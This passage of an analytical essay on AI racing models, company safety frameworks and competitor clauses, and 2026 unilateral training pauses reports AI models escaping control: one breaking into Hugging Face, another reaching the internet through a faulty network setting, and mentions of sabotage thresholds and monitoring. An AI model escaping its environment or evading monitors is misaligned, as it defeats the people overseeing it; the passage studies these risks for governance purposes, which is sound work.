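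Gan's estimate of the prize's importance depends on whether Gan first removes the prize or the shared-hazard problem. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes only 39%, for an average of 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the harm gives three times as much weight to every advantage of speed. If Gan assumes a 25% risk under racing instead of 75%, the prize's average share falls to 44%, making the shared hazard the more important force. The common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8%.

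### More safety research, more developers and open publication

Requiring more safety research reduces the risk, but developers offset part of the benefit by speeding up. In Gan's model, when every developer's safety share rises from 5% to 25% of its computing power, racing developers raise their share for capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving none to serve customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75.0% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed to the 25% safety share lowers it to 4.1%.

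The offset is probably too large, because developers in this model lose nothing by abandoning their customers, whereas a real company needs revenue to pay for its computing power. The pattern matches the earlier example in which developers used better safety to gain performance, except that the offset here is only partial. If safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. The developers in Gan's model speed up in response, so the risk falls only to 66%.

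Risk also rises with the number of developers. With two, the equilibrium research share is 11% and the risk is 53%. With three, the share is 50% and the risk is 75%. With four or five, developers race at the maximum share of 95% and the risk is 81%. Each additional developer gives the others one more rival to take the prize from, and every developer counts a smaller part of the total harm. Gan holds the industry's hazard at any given research share constant as developers are added, so these increases come only from behaviour. If each extra developer instead brings its own hazard, individual research shares can fall beyond three developers as the prize becomes harder to win, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five developers.

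If every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, nobody can get ahead, so speed no longer improves anyone's chance of winning the prize. Each developer's research also advances the shared frontier and raises the shared hazard. A developer that speeds up then gains only what the whole group gains, and research falls to 0.06%, the same as under the common rule, without any limit on speed.

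Gan presents this as an ideal case. In practice, a delay before publication restores a head start, developers may keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what domestic ones publish. The model also treats catastrophe as a loss of control, so its results leave out criminal use of published findings. The harm from such use could outweigh the benefit of publishing a dangerous method.

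Restraint by one developer reduces the risk much less than a rule for all developers. If a single developer cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Voluntary measures that do not limit speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026, do not slow the race in this model.

### A danger that cancels out

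In a preprint first posted in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous danger may fail to deter. Two competitors each decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to do so pays a cost I and succeeds with probability π, in which case it gains a prize worth V. If it fails, both competitors suffer a loss D. When the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

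Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

Each competitor wants to lead if the first payoff is higher than the second. Both include the expected loss, (1 − π)D, so it cancels out, and leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose V is 40, I is 10, D is 200 and the chance of success is 80%. The leader's expected payoff is 32 − 40 − 10 = −18, and the follower's is −40. Both would do better if nobody deployed, since their payoffs would be zero, but each would rather lead than follow. If D rises to 2,000, the payoffs fall to −378 and −400, and leading is still better by 22. Tan calls the range of prizes for which competitors deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". This region grows with D, because a worse disaster raises the prize needed to justify deployment but not the prize needed to start a rush.

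In nuclear deterrence, a state can preserve the peace by refraining from a first strike, so the worse a war would be, the stronger its reason to wait. In Tan's model, waiting does not prevent disaster because the rival deploys AI instead.

Beliefs about safety can make the rush worse. Suppose a competitor thinks its own chance of success is 80% and its rival's is 70%. If the loss from a disaster, D, is 200, deploying first reduces the expected loss by 20, which is more than the deployment cost of 10. The competitor would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, and a larger D would give it more reason to hurry. Tan therefore expects that a smaller disaster, serving as a warning, could speed up the race unless it also led governments to change the payoffs.

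Sharing the prize is one such change. In the numerical example, guaranteeing the follower about 44% of the prize would delay deployment until the two competitors together could expect to gain from it. Tan also proposes a liability that only the deploying competitor pays, which doesn't cancel out. But the full liability would be twice D, and no company could post that much against a global catastrophe.

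### Verification near the finish

Tan expects verification to help early in a race. If reliable monitoring shows that a rival is years from deploying a system, the leader can continue safety research without fear of losing its lead. Near the end, the same information could cause a rush. A competitor that sees its rival about to deploy may release its own unfinished system first because it expects to lose everything otherwise.

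Tan argues for this conclusion informally, because the model's equations do not include monitoring. The conclusion is consistent with *Racing to the Precipice*, which finds that developers take more risks when they learn that a race is close. However, it also requires the laggard to have a system it can deploy and to believe that deploying an unsafe system will stop its rival from winning. Without a deployable system, the laggard can only wait or interfere with the leader.

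Developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model instead use monitoring to check whether a rival is keeping to an agreed pace. They can respond at any time because no single deployment ends the competition. A developer could be in that position for years and then come to believe that one deployment will decide the outcome. Tan proposes sharing the prize before that happens, so that a developer beaten in the final stage loses less.

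### Why the models disagree

| | Fudenberg and Koh | Gan | Tan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What developers choose** | Their speed at every moment | One fixed share of computing power for research | When to deploy |
| **What they compete for** | Continuing profits | A prize, though losers keep a business | A prize that goes almost entirely to the first |
| **What makes AI dangerous** | Capability getting ahead of safety | High capability and rapid progress with too little safety knowledge | Deployment before safety research is complete |
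| **If one developer holds back** | Its rival may hold back too | Its rivals slow down only partly | Its rival deploys and exposes both to disaster |
| **Effect of greater danger** | Makes pacing possible, then rules out constant racing | Slows developers if delay would reduce the danger | A costlier disaster does not delay deployment |
| **Effect of seeing rivals' progress** | Makes pacing easier to sustain | Removes the race if all findings are shared at once | Helps early but may cause a rush at the end |

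None of the three preprints uses data on how companies choose their speed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations, and reports checking the output. Tan correctly concludes that the suicide region grows with D, but the formal statement of this result subtracts the two thresholds in the wrong order and so has the wrong sign.

Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "danger". Fudenberg and Koh vary how likely a disaster is, while Tan's main result concerns how much damage it does. A lower chance of success does discourage deployment in Tan's model, because it makes the prize less likely. With a deployment cost of 10, the prize must be worth 12.5 to start a rush if the chance of success is 80%, and 25 if it is 40%.

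Developers in Gan's model choose their speed mainly by how much a month of delay would reduce the danger. Doubling the hazard at every level of capability would double the value of waiting, so racing developers would slow down. But if the danger is greater because safety research is less productive, they may speed up. When Gan reduces that productivity by a quarter, the risk at the original speed rises from 75% to 86%, yet developers increase their research to the maximum because they now learn less by waiting.

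The models differ most in what a developer expects to happen if it waits. Tan compares deploying first with watching a rival deploy, and leaves out the possibility that both wait. Tan defends this omission by assuming that the race is already under way, so a rival will accelerate by default. Tan also notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in 2025 that mutual restraint can be stable when competitors choose before a race begins.

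The result changes if the rival might also wait. Suppose that if both wait, nobody deploys and each gets zero. In the numerical example with D at 200, a competitor should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 55% likely to wait. With D at 2,000, that threshold falls to 5.5%. As the disaster gets worse, a competitor has to be more confident that its rival will deploy regardless before it makes sense to go first.

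## Setting one company's safeguards when rivals' are weaker

Companies have to write their safety frameworks without knowing which of these models is right. Each must decide how to respond if a rival releases an equally dangerous AI model with weaker safeguards. Matching the rival may add to the danger, but refusing to may leave the company behind the frontier and protect hardly anyone. Several developers address this with a competitor clause, a provision in their safety framework that changes their obligations according to what rivals do.

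### What the clauses allow

Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, as Williams and colleagues describe, Anthropic widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no competitor clause in their first frameworks, but both added one in 2025.

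The table compares four companies' clauses. The Google DeepMind and Meta clauses are the versions that Williams and colleagues examined in October 2025, and either company may have changed its clause since.

| Framework | Trigger | Evidence required | Permitted change | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic 2.2, 14 May 2025 (since replaced)** | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | No standard stated | Anthropic may lower its required safeguards | It acknowledges the overall risk from AI, including its own, and presses the US government to regulate |
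| **Anthropic 3.0, 24 February 2026, and 3.4, 8 July 2026** | Three scenarios that depend on Anthropic's lead and competitors' safeguards | "Clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors | Anthropic must delay if necessary in two scenarios, and elsewhere may cite rivals' risks as part of its case for going ahead | A published report explains how the comparison with competitors affected the decision |
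| **OpenAI version 2, 15 April 2025** | Another developer has a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards | OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" this | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if overall risk does not rise meaningfully and it stays more protective than the rival | It acknowledges the change publicly and shares information to support its claim |
| **Google DeepMind 3.0, 22 September 2025** | Its model is not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security | None stated | It may adjust its recommended security level | None stated |
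| **Meta, February 2025** | A catastrophe scenario could happen without Meta's model | None stated | The model does not count as critical | None stated |

OpenAI's clause sets the most conditions, but Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it soon after it appeared. One weakness is that the minimum level of safeguards it allows depends on the least careful developer. Suppose four companies' safeguards rate 9, 8, 8 and 7 out of 10, and a newcomer with an equally capable model enters at 2. If all four had OpenAI's clause, each could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the newcomer. The rule against a meaningful increase in overall risk might prevent this, but a company would first have to decide how large an increase is meaningful.

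This clause may not last. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was still using the existing framework two weeks later. Its *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 announcement of version 2 and designated Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

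Meta builds the comparison into the threshold itself. A model is critical only if the catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week and both used this test, each could correctly claim that the catastrophe was possible with the other's model alone, so neither model would count as critical. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

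Google DeepMind's clause is easier to defend because it concerns the security of model weights. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, guarding another against theft does very little to protect the public. The EU's code of practice appears to let developers make a similar comparison with open models when they set security measures. The reasoning is weaker when the rival's model is available only as an online service, because its owner can still add filters or withdraw it, whereas a thief keeps a stolen copy.

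### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 (2026) replaced this commitment. It separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The latter are recommendations that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

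Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its description of the previous policy as taking no account of rivals exaggerates the change, since version 2.2 already let Anthropic weaken its safeguards in response to a less careful developer.

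Version 3.4, the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps the same structure. The next table summarises its four capability thresholds.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons** | Maintain or improve its current filters, access controls and security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
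| **Replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons** | Extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of misuse, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security |
| **Sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors** | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour, on monitoring and on the overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
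| **Automate AI research or greatly accelerate it** | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, and publish reports that outsiders review | A strong argument that covers attacks by leading states, malicious insiders and dangerous goals in the AI itself |

The two columns are similar for the first threshold, where Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. For the last threshold, it expects to lead the industry but says it cannot guarantee safety alone. Cooperation would also make the recommendations easier to follow. For example, developers bound by a credible common regime would not have to guard their model weights against each other.

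An appendix describes three scenarios in which competitors' conduct affects what Anthropic must do:

- Anthropic is in the lead. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This obligation ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
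- Competitors have strong safeguards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument, it will delay as needed until its own overall protection is at least as good.
- A competitor has a better safeguard. If Anthropic could adopt something as good at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but it will not necessarily delay anything.

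"Highly capable" refers only to the last threshold in the table. Under version 3.4, a model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. If automation only offset a slowdown from other causes, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. The first two scenarios therefore never require a delay for a less capable model, even one that could help someone make a biological weapon.

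They also don't require a delay when a close rival has weak safeguards. Suppose Anthropic needs six months to complete its safety argument for a highly capable model, and a careless rival is four months behind. Anthropic would have to delay at first, but it could proceed without finishing the argument once it no longer considered its lead significant. The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* is in a similar position, because its lead limits how careful it can be and still win. Anthropic's obligation to delay begins only when there is "clear evidence" that no rival is close, but it ends when Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant.

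In such a case, Anthropic would have to justify its decision in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. If it judges the industry's absolute risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, the report must cover four further subjects:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it expects from continuing
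- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve the report. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint some of the company's directors, must approve it too. Anthropic also promises to say when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. This would prevent the selective reporting possible in the earlier ransom example.

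However, a decision based on rivals' weak safeguards does not by itself require external review. Review is compulsory only if a report on a highly capable model leaves out information that matters to the assessment, or if the trust asks for a review, a power it gained in April 2026.

In another clarification that April, Anthropic (2026) said it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. Version 3.4 adds that the company would "strongly consider" doing so. But rivals and regulators cannot rely on this freedom as they could on a promise, because they don't know when Anthropic would use it.

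### Can a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic's argument is most convincing for a developer that is much safer than its rivals, though most developers probably want to believe this of themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and four rivals have a 1% chance each. If the careful developer stops, the industry's total risk falls by about 0.2 percentage points. That benefit disappears if its absence makes each rival 0.05 points more dangerous, perhaps because the rivals lose access to its safety research. If the careful developer also had a 1% chance, each rival would have to become about 0.25 points more dangerous to cancel the benefit.

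Pausing alone looks better in Gan's model, because rivals slow down somewhat too. But the developer that pauses in the model continues its safety research as before, so the model leaves out the loss to safety research that Anthropic fears. The size of that loss would depend on the length of the pause. A company could study its existing models for some months without falling far behind, but after several years it might lack both the revenue and the advanced models its researchers need.

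Williams and colleagues also suggest a financial reason for competitor clauses, which is that companies may not want to bear costs their rivals avoid. They cite Holden Karnofsky's 2024 essay *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which describes a "high-stakes, global technology race". In such a race, an unconditional promise could become so expensive that the company breaks it, and others would have been better off knowing its real intentions from the start. Williams and colleagues add that strict safety can also help a company commercially by attracting customers and staff, preparing it for later regulation and protecting its reputation after an accident.

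In the assurance game, a company that drops an unconditional commitment takes away some of the confidence a rival needs to keep its own safeguards. This is true even if the company never expected to keep the commitment in every case. If two developers each promise to hold back only after seeing strong evidence that the other has done so, both may wait for the other to go first, so their promises do little to start joint restraint even though they are compatible with it.

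Williams and colleagues raised other objections four months before version 3.0 appeared. They argued that competitor clauses let the least responsible company set the standard for everyone, and that safety could then erode suddenly or through accumulating small concessions. They also suggested that a company would find it hard to call a harm unforeseeable if it had identified the danger, protected people from it and then removed the protection because of a competitor.

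A company whose AI model causes harm could argue that a rival's model would have caused the same harm anyway. A similar argument arises when a worker spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could claim that the worker would have become ill anyway because of the others. Some courts would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect the worker. If courts treated AI developers the same way, this argument alone would not free the company from liability.

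Anthropic's February rewrite had mixed effects on these problems. Version 3.0 requires more analysis and higher approval than version 2.2 did for a decision based on rivals' conduct. But version 2.2 treated weaker safeguards as an exception to a general commitment, and version 3.0 contains no such commitment. People who valued the old policy mainly as a promise to stop have good reason to see this as a loss, although the promise was never as firm as the policy's opening lines suggested.

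### Three judgements about a rival

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) set out three things a company would have to establish before it could weaken its safeguards without increasing the total risk. The rival's model must have crossed the capability threshold, the rival's safeguards must be weaker, and weakening the company's own safeguards must not add meaningfully to the risk. None of the frameworks explains how a company would check these points.

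Companies find it hard to judge their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, and judging a rival's is harder. A company may have to rely on the rival's publications, which can be incomplete or exaggerated and may use tests that are not comparable. Working together on evaluations, as companies have sometimes done, would help.

Safeguards are harder to see from outside. A company may keep some secret, and watching its model's behavior won't reveal every precaution taken before release. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work.

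A company may weaken its own protection needlessly if it overestimates how dangerous a rival's model is or underestimates how well the rival controls it. Commercial pressure makes both mistakes tempting. Even if the company is 80% sure of each of the three judgements, it can be only about 51% sure that all three are right, assuming the chances of error are independent.

A company that underestimates a rival's safeguards can cause the rival to weaken them. Suppose companies A and B both have safeguards that rate 8 out of 10, but A believes that B's rate only 4 and lowers its own to 5. B now has a rival with weaker safeguards and could drop to 6 under a clause like OpenAI's. A might then conclude that it was right about B, even though B lowered its safeguards only in response to A's mistake.

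### When attackers can switch

The effect on total risk depends on the kind of harm. For misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions under which a company could match a weaker rival without adding to the risk:

- Awareness: attackers know about the rival's less protected model.
- Easy switching: they can move to it with little trouble.
- No gain from combining models: having access to both is no more useful than having access to one.

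They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public, and an attacker may choose a famous model over a more useful one. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from an online service to a model that the attacker has to run can take money and skill. On the third condition, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt's experiment with insecure code showed that two models can sometimes do together what neither can do alone.

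In an invented example, company A has a strong filter and its rival B has a weaker one, but their models are equally capable. Of 100 attackers who start with A, 5 can beat both filters, 45 can beat only B's, and 50 can beat neither. Five attackers succeed if none switch to B, but 50 succeed if everyone A blocks does.

With A's strong filter in place, 5 attackers succeed at A, and the other 95 can give up or switch to B. If all 95 switch, 45 of them succeed at B, for a total of 50. The total would be the same if A weakened its filter to B's level, because the same 50 attackers would then succeed at A.

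If only half of the blocked attackers switch to B, an average of 22.5 of the 45 who could beat B's filter will try it. With the 5 who succeed at A, that makes 27.5 successes. Weakening A's filter would raise the total to 50. In general, if a share w of the blocked attackers switch, 5 + 45w succeed while A keeps its strong filter.

| Blocked attackers who switch to B | Successes with A's strong filter | Successes after A weakens it | Increase |
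|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **90%** | 45.5 | 50 | 4.5 |
| **50%** | 27.5 | 50 | 22.5 |
| **None** | 5 | 50 | 45 |

Blocked attackers will move to B only if they know about it and find it easy to switch. If 60% of them know about B, and 80% of those are willing to switch, only 48% will do so. In that case, weakening A's filter would still nearly double the number of successful attacks.

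OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than the rival would limit the damage but not prevent it. Suppose A weakened its filter only partly, so that 30 of the 50 attackers could beat it. If half of the other 20 switched to B, there would be 40 successes, compared with 27.5 under the strong filter.

Weakening one company's safeguards can increase harm even if every attacker they block would switch to a rival's model, because attackers may do more harm with both models than with one. Suppose each of 50 attackers causes 1 unit of harm with one model and 1.2 with both. While company A keeps its strong filter, 45 attackers can use only company B's model and 5 can use both, so they cause 51 units in total. If A weakens its filter, all 50 can use both and the total rises to 60, about 18% more harm from the same number of attackers.

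For accidents, the number of people who use each model matters more than whether attackers can switch. Suppose that each year a chatbot with weak safeguards gives seriously harmful medical advice to one user in a million, and a chatbot with strong safeguards does so to one in ten million. If company B has 10 million users and weak safeguards, its chatbot harms about 10 people a year. If company A has 90 million users and strong safeguards, its chatbot harms about 9. If A weakened its safeguards to match B's, its chatbot would harm about 90, and the total would rise from 19 to 100. B's weak safeguards don't excuse A for weakening its own, since A's users are no safer when another company's product is equally dangerous.

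The argument is also weak when the danger is that a model escapes human control. Williams and colleagues point out that a second risky model could double the probability of an escape. Several escaped models might also make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code. A competitor clause that treats all these harms alike will therefore permit some reductions in safeguards that it should forbid. OpenAI's clause applies separately to each area of capability, so the company can at least reach different conclusions about, for example, biological weapons and cyberattacks.

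### Companies that slowed down alone

Several times in 2026, a frontier developer slowed down without an agreement that its rivals would do the same. The table lists the main cases. During pretraining, a model learns from very large amounts of data. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks and the developer's system rewards successful attempts.

| Company and date | What it stopped or delayed | Stated length | Circumstances |
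|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, announced 18 August** | Reinforcement learning to prepare models for deployment | About two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and signs that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold |
| **OpenAI, from 20 September** | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training had reached the internet |
| **OpenAI, confirmed 18 November** | GPT-6.1 Astra | Not stated | OpenAI wanted more time to meet its safety standards |
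| **Anthropic, announced 30 November** | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard and said no incident had prompted the delay |

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI also paused its largest training run and made new monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds roughly 20% to the computing power required. If OpenAI had no spare computers, a 100-day run could take 120 days, and a rival without such monitoring could finish 20 days sooner. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

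IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the September halt began when a research model used a faulty network setting to get limited internet access. OpenAI has since added a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and acknowledged that its new safety requirements slowed its releases. Holding back a release costs revenue, but it doesn't necessarily slow research, because a company may still be able to use the model internally.

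Anthropic used its delay to strengthen security and alignment, the work of making a model's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay affected only the next generation of models and that Anthropic's existing products remained available.

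The two companies slowed down at different times. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments in August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. But it announced the delay to its next model ten weeks after OpenAI's September halt began, and until then had planned to start pretraining in November. Both companies gave internal reasons for slowing down. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said that its pause hurt its competitive position, and that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

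These cases show that companies can slow down alone and sometimes will. In a race where even the smallest lead wins everything, 11 days could decide the outcome, so the developers were probably not acting as if they were in the last stage of such a race. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that leading US companies are often only a few months apart. An 11-day halt would use up about an eighth of a three-month lead, and a six-week delay nearly half. Either would be a real sacrifice, but the company could still be ahead afterwards.

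It is less clear that the companies were acting for the benefit of others. OpenAI had to repair its security after its models escaped, and a company that cared only about its finances and reputation might have done the same. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be public-spirited or purely self-interested, and that after a serious failure a public-spirited company would pause 90% of the time and a self-interested one 80%. A pause should then raise the observer's estimate that the company is public-spirited from 50% to only 53%. If public-spirited companies would delay without any incident 30% of the time and self-interested ones 10%, such a delay should raise the estimate from 50% to 75%.

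With these invented numbers, Anthropic's November delay is the more informative case. However, stronger security also protects Anthropic's trade secrets, and the evidence for the original November schedule comes from Anthropic. OpenAI's incidents and pauses are easier to connect to each other, but outsiders still have to trust OpenAI's account of what it stopped.

The cases are also a poor test of whether one company's restraint leads rivals to follow. Anthropic slowed down after OpenAI did, but OpenAI's example, new evidence about AI systems escaping their test environments and pressure from governments could all have contributed. A better test would need several pauses that rivals could observe, along with a record of what those rivals had planned beforehand.

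None of these pauses has been long enough for a rival with weaker safeguards to take the lead, which would be the hardest case. Anthropic's policy would not require the company to accept such a delay, and OpenAI's 2025 clause could allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards instead.

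## Agreeing and enforcing common rules among companies

A company can hold back for longer if its rivals have to do the same. Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate by investing in safety: they trust others to do so too, everyone gains more from joint restraint, a company that is careful alone loses less, a company that takes advantage of careful rivals gains less, and everyone loses more if all of them cut back on safety.

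The assurance game can show how much each condition matters. In the original version, a developer gets 3 if both developers keep their safeguards, 0 if only it keeps them, 2 if only it cuts them and 1 if both cut them. With these payoffs, it keeps its safeguards if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will. The table changes one of these invented payoffs at a time and matches each condition to a practical measure.

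| Condition | Change to the payoffs | Confidence needed in the rival | Practical measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | None | Still 50%, but easier to reach | Evaluators who confirm that rivals keep their safeguards |
| **Shared upside** | Joint restraint pays 4 instead of 3 | 33% | Joint safety research, or customers who pay more for safer products |
| **Low exposure** | Lone restraint pays 0.5 instead of 0 | 33% | Profit sharing that compensates a slower company |
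| **Low advantage** | Lone cutting pays 1 instead of 2 | 33% | A limit on speed |
| **Shared downside** | Joint cutting pays 0.5 instead of 1 | 33% | Better evidence about what a disaster would cost the companies |

A fine on every developer that cuts safety lowers the payoff from cutting it, whether or not rivals do the same, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma. Shared losses are less reliable because they encourage restraint only if restraint makes the loss less likely. In Tan's model it doesn't, because the rival deploys anyway.

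Askell and colleagues add that changes in trust between companies can reinforce themselves. When a company sees a rival's trust in it rise or fall, it has reason to adjust its own trust in the rival the same way. One misread incident could therefore start a decline in trust, so companies would do well to hear a rival's explanation before they respond.

### Sharing findings and testing each other's models

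The least demanding measure is for companies to tell each other about safety methods and incidents. This makes restraint easier, since a company that reads about a faulty test environment can fix its own before anything goes wrong. But a company that reports a failure faces embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits, while its rivals get much of the benefit. It can avoid these consequences by staying silent, as Google did for weeks about the Irregular incidents, or by publishing a report too vague to use.

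Competition for staff may spread some good practices without any agreement among companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asked recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they had turned down. After a few had done so, he reports, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in this account, and the method works only for practices that applicants know and care about, which probably excludes details such as the length of pre-release tests for most applicants.

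Companies can also test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2025 with models they had already released. In July 2026, xAI founder Elon Musk suggested that competitors review each other's models before release, according to Business Standard. A rival's experts know where to look for faults and have a strong incentive to find them, so they are more likely than most reviewers to notice when a company has weakened its safeguards. If customers or regulators learn what they found, weakening safeguards becomes less profitable.

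The same motive makes rivals unreliable judges. They could exaggerate a fault to delay a competitor, or copy what they learn. Early access would also show each company how close the others are, and in the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, that knowledge makes a leader less careful. A company could submit a more cautious version of its model than the one it later sells, so testers would need a way to check that the two match.

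### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator with no rival product avoids some of these problems. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

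Anthropic started with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

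Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

Embedded evaluators increase trust between competitors and shorten the time in which a company could secretly exceed an agreed pace. They make cutting safety less profitable only if somebody acts on what they find. They also depend on the company's goodwill. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and CNA reports that both had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, to protect trade secrets. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that for this reason the promise of employee-like access has not been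 fully kept.

Enforcement also depends on having enough auditors. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer, and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. A company might be able to hide a problem from six people without lying, by giving them more documents than they have time to read.

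In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. For the study, which began before the embedded arrangement, METR saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. This access let METR reach a conclusion that rivals and regulators could hardly have worked out from public information. But Anthropic redacted a lot of the evidence, partly because an explanation of the speed-up could help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to take part of METR's conclusion on trust.

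### A common standards body

If each company hires its own evaluator, the evaluators may compete to be easy to work with, and their results will be hard to compare. A common body could give every company the same tests. Hassabis proposed such a body in July 2026. According to Business Standard, it would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe.

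*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, describes four arrangements for stopping work when tests reveal dangerous capabilities:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree with each other to pause under certain conditions.
- Developers use the same auditor and agree that all will pause if any of their models fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

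When companies share an auditor and one company's failure stops them all, the leaders have a reason to help weaker companies pass. But a company that has fallen behind may welcome a pause, and could cause one by submitting a model it expects to fail. Stopping only the company that failed would reduce this opportunity, but it would also give the leaders less reason to help.

Members can also weaken a standards body by controlling its budget, writing easy tests, or training their models to pass its particular tests. And a company that dislikes a result can leave, because a purely private body lacks the backing of a regulator, which the American nuclear industry's inspection scheme has.

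### Sharing the winner's profits

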